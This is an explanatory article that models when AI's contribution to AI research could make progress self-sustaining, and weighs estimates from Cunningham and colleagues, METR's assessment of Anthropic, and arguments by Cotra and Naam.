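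The potential gain is how much more productive a better AI would make research if nothing got in the way. Some of this gain is usually lost before it reaches the next system, because the AI's ideas fail tests or have to wait for someone to review them. The realised gain, which is the numerator of the fraction, is what remains after these losses.

For example, an advance in AI could make research 3 per cent more productive while making the next advance 2 per cent harder. If half of that gain is lost because staff can't check the machines' work fast enough, the reproduction number is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the effects of the advance fade. If the company speeds up its checks so that 80 per cent of the gain gets through, the number rises to 2.4 ÷ 2 = 1.2, and the effects grow from one round to the next, even though the AI is as capable as before.

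This is why the number can pass one at any level of capability. It might be above one for a mediocre AI in a well-organised laboratory but below one for a brilliant AI in a badly organised laboratory.

Fast progress doesn't prove that the reproduction number is above one. If a company doubles its research effort, it makes advances twice as fast, but further advances also get harder twice as fast. In Burtsev's basic model these effects cancel out, so the reproduction number stays the same. A number just above one may have little visible effect at first, because improvements take time to be built into a better system. Even with unlimited research effort, the effects of an advance can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each development cycle. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, they grow by at most 44 per cent a year.

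Burtsev simulated this on a scale from 0, today's capability, to 1, the furthest that current methods can go. He put AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, purely for illustration. The share of gains that gets through starts at half and rises with capability, while research gets harder as capability approaches 1. The rows below differ only in potential gain, and their capability ranges follow from Burtsev's formula.

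| Potential gain | Capability range where the reproduction number is above one | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a potential gain of 3, the tipping point is well below the human level. The number passes one there and falls back below one before machines reach AGI, so the acceleration is over by then. With a potential gain of 0.5, the number never gets near one, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. The dates are weak forecasts because the 24-year baseline comes from surveys of experts and nobody has measured the potential gain. Burtsev chose its values to produce different patterns.

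Companies may also be able to sustain the acceleration together when none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published results and tools. An equal advance at both then leads to 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as much progress at each in the next round, which is above the threshold of 1.

### How acceleration can end

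In Burtsev's simulations, the number falls below one because research gets harder near a fixed limit. A new scientific idea could move the limit and start another period of acceleration, so there might be several such periods, with slower progress in between.

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for similar reasons. Some algorithms have little room for improvement. If code already achieves half of a chip's possible performance, further work can at most double its speed. AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If training a model requires two kinds of calculation that each use half of the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing, training becomes only about twice as efficient. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other half.

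Progress may also accelerate only in narrow abilities. An AI that improves algorithms mainly needs to be good at that one task, and computers can often check its results quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may improve quickly at this kind of work while its usefulness in the wider economy grows much more slowly. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate for some time without producing anything most people would call superintelligence.

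### The last human step

None of this is specific to human-level intelligence. Matching human ability may still matter, because the tasks left to people can delay a whole research project, as in the earlier example with ten tasks.

Suppose machines take over a fraction *f* of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and do it *s* times as fast as people. People still do the rest at the old speed. The whole project then runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast as before. This can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however large *s* becomes.

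| Share of the work that machines do | Greatest possible speed-up | Speed-up if machines are 1,000 times as fast | Further speed-up from automating the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 500 |
| 90% | 10 | 9.9 | 101 |
| 99% | 100 | 91 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |

Automating the last human tasks makes research about a hundred times faster if people were still doing 10 per cent of the original work, but only twice as fast if they were doing 0.1 per cent. The speedup is large only when machines are far faster than people and the remaining human tasks take a fair amount of time.

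The last human step also weakens the feedback loop. If machines do 90 per cent of the work at 1,000 times human speed, nearly all the project's time is spent waiting for people. Making the machines another 1 per cent faster then speeds up the project by only about 0.009 per cent, so better AI barely speeds up the next improvement. Once people no longer have to do anything, machines that are 1 per cent faster make the whole project 1 per cent faster. Removing the last human step could therefore take the feedback from almost nothing to full strength, and the tipping point would then lie close to the point where machines match people at research.

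The argument depends on how strictly research needs every task. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. More of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another, as when researchers run many quick tests and spend less time planning. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one input can't replace another and higher when it can. In Tadepalli's model, the limit on the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*) when this elasticity is 0, as in the table. When the elasticity is 0.5, the limit is 1/(1 − *f*)², so automating 90 per cent of the work could make research up to 100 times as fast.

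Tadepalli also shows that acceleration can sustain itself even if people always have something left to do. If the human share of the work keeps halving, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the limit on the speed-up doubles each time, from 10-fold to 20-fold to 40-fold. People don't hold research back permanently as long as this limit rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

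Self-improvement can also fail to sustain itself when machines can do every task, if there are too few of them. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computers to run the equivalent of 500 more. Even if the machines can do everything, research effort can't exceed that of 1,500 researchers. With the same staff and chips, research effort can grow further only if the machines produce more work per unit of computing power. Tadepalli's model therefore requires machines to take over the remaining human work quickly enough and to become more efficient quickly enough at the work they already do.

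### When the experiments have to wait

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs automated researchers but leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. If there isn't enough for experiments, extra researchers might have to wait to run theirs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates to what extent additional thinking can replace computing power. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when wages rose relative to the price of computing. If companies can easily substitute computing power for labor, they should respond by buying much more computing power per employee. If research needs both in fixed proportions, that ratio should hardly change.

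Whitfill and Wu found that a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to computing prices was associated with a 2.58 per cent rise in research computing per employee. This elasticity of substitution, 2.58, means that computing power and thinking can easily replace each other. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the biggest models, because a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. When they adjusted for the size of the biggest models, the estimate fell to about −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

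The two estimates have very different implications for a company whose machines can fully replace human researchers but whose supply of chips is fixed:

- If the elasticity of substitution is above one, research effort can keep growing with the number of automated researchers. Growth becomes explosive if the direct effect of existing algorithms on new gains, plus the effect of extra research effort, comes to more than one. Whitfill and Wu consider this possible.
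- If it is below one, research effort eventually hits a ceiling, and growth becomes explosive only if the direct effect is above one by itself. In that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The ceiling can still be high. If research spending is split evenly between thinking and computing power, unlimited thinking in Whitfill and Wu's model could multiply research effort by at most 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, but by up to 16 at an elasticity of 0.8. So research might accelerate dramatically before a shortage of chips ends the acceleration.

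The data are too weak to decide between the estimates. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error does no harm. If the ratio changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a third. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from above one (2.58) to below one (0.89) when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices in another way.

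Better algorithms don't automatically solve the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. A more promising approach is to learn more from small experiments. If researchers can predict how a method will work on a large model from a test one thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would take. A fixed advantage of this kind only raises the limit. To remove the limit, machines would have to keep getting better at such predictions.

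The computing power for training the final model could also limit self-improvement. Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a nearly 7,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for about 2,700-fold of that, which leaves only about 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at any size. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore find far fewer improvements than past gains suggest. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well without more chips.

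In the METR note, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that none of the possible bottlenecks has overwhelming evidence behind it, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### When does matching people make the difference?

To see the role of human parity, suppose better algorithms help research only by letting a company run more automated researchers on the same computers. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then allows 1 per cent more automated researchers. Let *m* be the percentage by which this raises total research effort. It ranges from 0, if something else limits research and the extra researchers sit idle, to 1, if research needs only automated researchers. Acceleration sustains itself when the return to research multiplied by *m* is above one.

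If the return to research is 0.8, the product can't exceed 0.8. Machines could then match people at every research task, and replace them all, without setting off self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas get harder to find too quickly. Chan and colleagues' condition for the period after full automation is also that the return to research must be above one.

If the return is 1.5, *m* has to be above about 0.67. Whether this requires parity depends on what holds research back:

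- If people have to do some fixed share of the work and machines are already fast and plentiful, *m* is close to 0. It jumps to 1 when machines can do the last human task. Parity is then necessary, and also sufficient as long as there is enough computing power for experiments.
- If machines can partly make up for the people who are missing, or if the human share shrinks quickly enough, *m* can pass 0.67 while people still do some of the work. Parity isn't necessary.
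- If experiments are the limit and thinking can't replace them, *m* falls towards 0 as the number of automated researchers grows, even when no people are involved. Parity isn't sufficient.

Wherever parity with AI researchers matters, the machines also have to be cheap enough for a company to run many copies.

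## Has AI research met that condition?

The fullest public estimate suggests that AI research hasn't met the condition, although the data are weak and AI's contribution to research is growing. Cunningham and colleagues made the estimate in September 2026 by putting rough numbers on three factors: the return to research, the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities. Under their condition, acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three is greater than one.

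### Nine per cent a point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They put the return to research at 1. From past models, they estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, which makes the third factor 6.5 (6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7). The second factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. So acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

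Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the Claude model of that time, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. Sixteen gains of 9 per cent in a row multiply to about four. The product of the three factors is therefore

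1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

If the return to research is 1, research effort must triple for efficiency to triple again in the same time. The seven points from the last tripling make research about 1.9 times as productive, so companies have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips. If they stopped, progress would slow.

All three numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues get a return to research of 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They infer the growth in effort from staff numbers and computing power for experiments, since companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on running AI researchers. That spending may be growing very fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year,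 the return is below 1, and the product is lower too.

Estimates of the growth in efficiency also differ. The table shows how the product changes if everything else stays the same.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | Initial training (the figure Cunningham and colleagues use) | 0.6 |
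| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process, a later estimate | 1.2 |

If the last estimate is right, AI research has already met the condition. But the calculation can give anything from 0.2 to 1.2, so it is weak evidence either way.

The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per index point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain from the latest point could therefore be much more than 9 per cent.

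### Are Anthropic's researchers four times as productive?

Anthropic's article *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, explains where the fourfold figure comes from. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because software developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

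Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the 4x figure literally, as a claim that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. On that reading, the claim is very unlikely to be true.

Anthropic has harder data on code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. For example, if coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the cube root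 of eight, or two.

Gains elsewhere seem to be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

Research also depends on experiments. If human work and experiments matter equally, staff who do four times as much only double the total research effort. One point on the index then raises research effort by about 4 per cent, and the product falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to show that even a very generous estimate falls short of the threshold.

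### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models are improving instead of measuring the separate factors. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

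The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'.

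METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR calls this guess very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025.

It matters whether the pace jumped once or is still rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. He notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for one. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

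Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration can last.

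METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), though AI companies give it free access to their models. When the assessment came out, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down. A high figure might attract investors but also alarm regulators, so it's hard to say whether a high or low figure would have suited the company better.

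Anthropic's own estimates were already close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

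### Comparing machines with researchers

AI now does most of the routine work at some companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites figures from November 2026 showing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday. But Tadepalli notes that each developer publishes different statistics, and it's unclear whether these are the ones that matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

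METR's "time horizon" is easier to compare across models. It is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *When AI builds itself* reports that it has been doubling about every four months, down from seven. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure for METR in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at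 coding.

Anthropic tests how well its AI models code by asking each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run. This skill is especially important if experiments are the bottleneck, because someone who chooses them well can learn more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it separately from coding. On each of eight AI research tasks, a person or a model described an experiment in words. A coding agent then wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, and the person or model chose the next experiment. This continued until they had used 40 hours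 of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

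This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. A model can reach an expert's result much sooner without ending up much further ahead, so whether progress appears to be accelerating depends on the measure.

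Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into an existing forecasting model. The model's probability that better choice of experiments could drive runaway growth by itself rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that real AI research resembles their eight tasks, which they chose for quick feedback and easily checked results.

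AI does worse at judging which problems are worth working on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Guessing would give 50 per cent. METR had models design new tests of AI systems. Its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

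A result in *When AI builds itself* looks more favourable to the models. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 51 per cent on the first set five months earlier, so the test shows that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

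Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both engineering and research, and considers them what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor. It doubts that people will keep their role for long, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and sudden insights are rare.

### A loop can double the pace without sustaining itself

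A company that improves its models twice as fast as before may still be well below the threshold. Suppose the product of the three factors is 0.5, and the company's staff and chips keep growing at their old rate. Each gain from the extra staff and chips leads to further gains half as large, a quarter as large and so on. The total is twice the original gain, so the pace doubles and then stays at that level. If the staff and chips stopped growing, the gains would shrink toward zero.

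If the three factors stay constant, the pace settles at 1 ÷ (1 − their product) times what it would be without the loop.

| Product of the three factors | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | never settles |

A product of about 0.47 would eventually produce METR's speed-up of 1.9, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.6 would produce a larger one. Their finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself is therefore consistent with METR's finding that progress has doubled.

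The pace would also be doubled for a while if the product were above one, because it takes time to respond to a stronger loop and must double before it can increase tenfold. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to know whether progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of people and chips. No leading company has tried holding them fixed, and none has much reason to.

### Superintelligence within a year?

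Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she infers from the doubled pace how much help researchers must be getting from AI, and thinks it is much more than the doubling seems to imply.

Suppose a company's models used to gain ten points a year, five from larger training runs and five from better algorithms. If they now gain 20 and the training runs are growing no faster, better algorithms must supply 15, three times as many as before. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold increase. She assumes that researchers' labour and experiments matter equally, so if experiments grow no faster than before, labour must rise by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more help every month to keep the new pace. Cotra therefore puts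 the current gain in labour at about tenfold, as if researchers had ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they then produce the next improvement sooner, the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion and points out that many informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

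The answer depends on whether the acceleration compounds, and the tenfold gain doesn't establish that. If labour is half of research, as Cotra assumes, the gain amounts to a little over three times as much research effort. Over the 16 points in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, that is an average of about 7 per cent a point. Anthropic's newer models have probably gained more than 16 points, which would lower the average. The latest points would have to be worth at least twice the average to pass the 15 per cent threshold. This is possible, since reports of AI's usefulness have risen so quickly, but the public evidence doesn't show it.

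Even under favourable assumptions, a large acceleration can take more than a year. Chan and colleagues calculated what might happen once AI does all AI research, if the return to research is above one and neither chips nor data hold it back. In their example, the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The growth rate is ten times as high about 17 months after people no longer have to do any of the research.

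### A loop five to ten times too weak?

The science fiction author and futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he sees no sign of a sudden explosion in the data. He still expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and he admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

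The gap is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' figures, where 15 per cent is only about 1.7 times 9 per cent. Naam uses their model, so the disagreement is mostly about its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues accept a fourfold gain in productivity for the sake of argument, while Naam argues that impressive AI figures run into sharply diminishing returns and that real research is harder than the tests. Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their pace, because progress keeps getting harder.

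Modest changes to the numbers can produce a gap like Naam's. Suppose AI has made researchers twice as productive instead of four times, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, and that human work is half of research. Research effort has then risen by a factor of only 1.4 over the 16 points, or about 2 per cent a point, which is about a seventh of what is required.

Naam published his argument in September, before METR's assessment, which counts against it. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam argues, its product would be between 0.1 and 0.2, and progress would be only 11 to 25 per cent faster. METR's central estimate is a 90 per cent speed-up, mostly due to AI. METR's lowest figures are close to Naam's, and the speed-up is smaller when all developers are included. Even so, on the evidence so far, Anthropic's loop looks stronger than Naam allows and weaker than Cotra's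 extrapolation requires.

### Faster progress before full parity

AI research at Anthropic appears to have sped up while machines were still worse than people at important parts of it. In 2026, people there still chose the problems and set the goals. So a large acceleration doesn't require a machine that can do everything a human researcher can.

Machines may still need to match people to pass the tipping point. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it, and the tasks left to people could hold research back more as machines get faster. If every task is essential, Cotra's tenfold gain would mean that AI has already taken over tasks that used to take at least nine tenths of Anthropic researchers' time, and automating the last tenth could still make an enormous difference.
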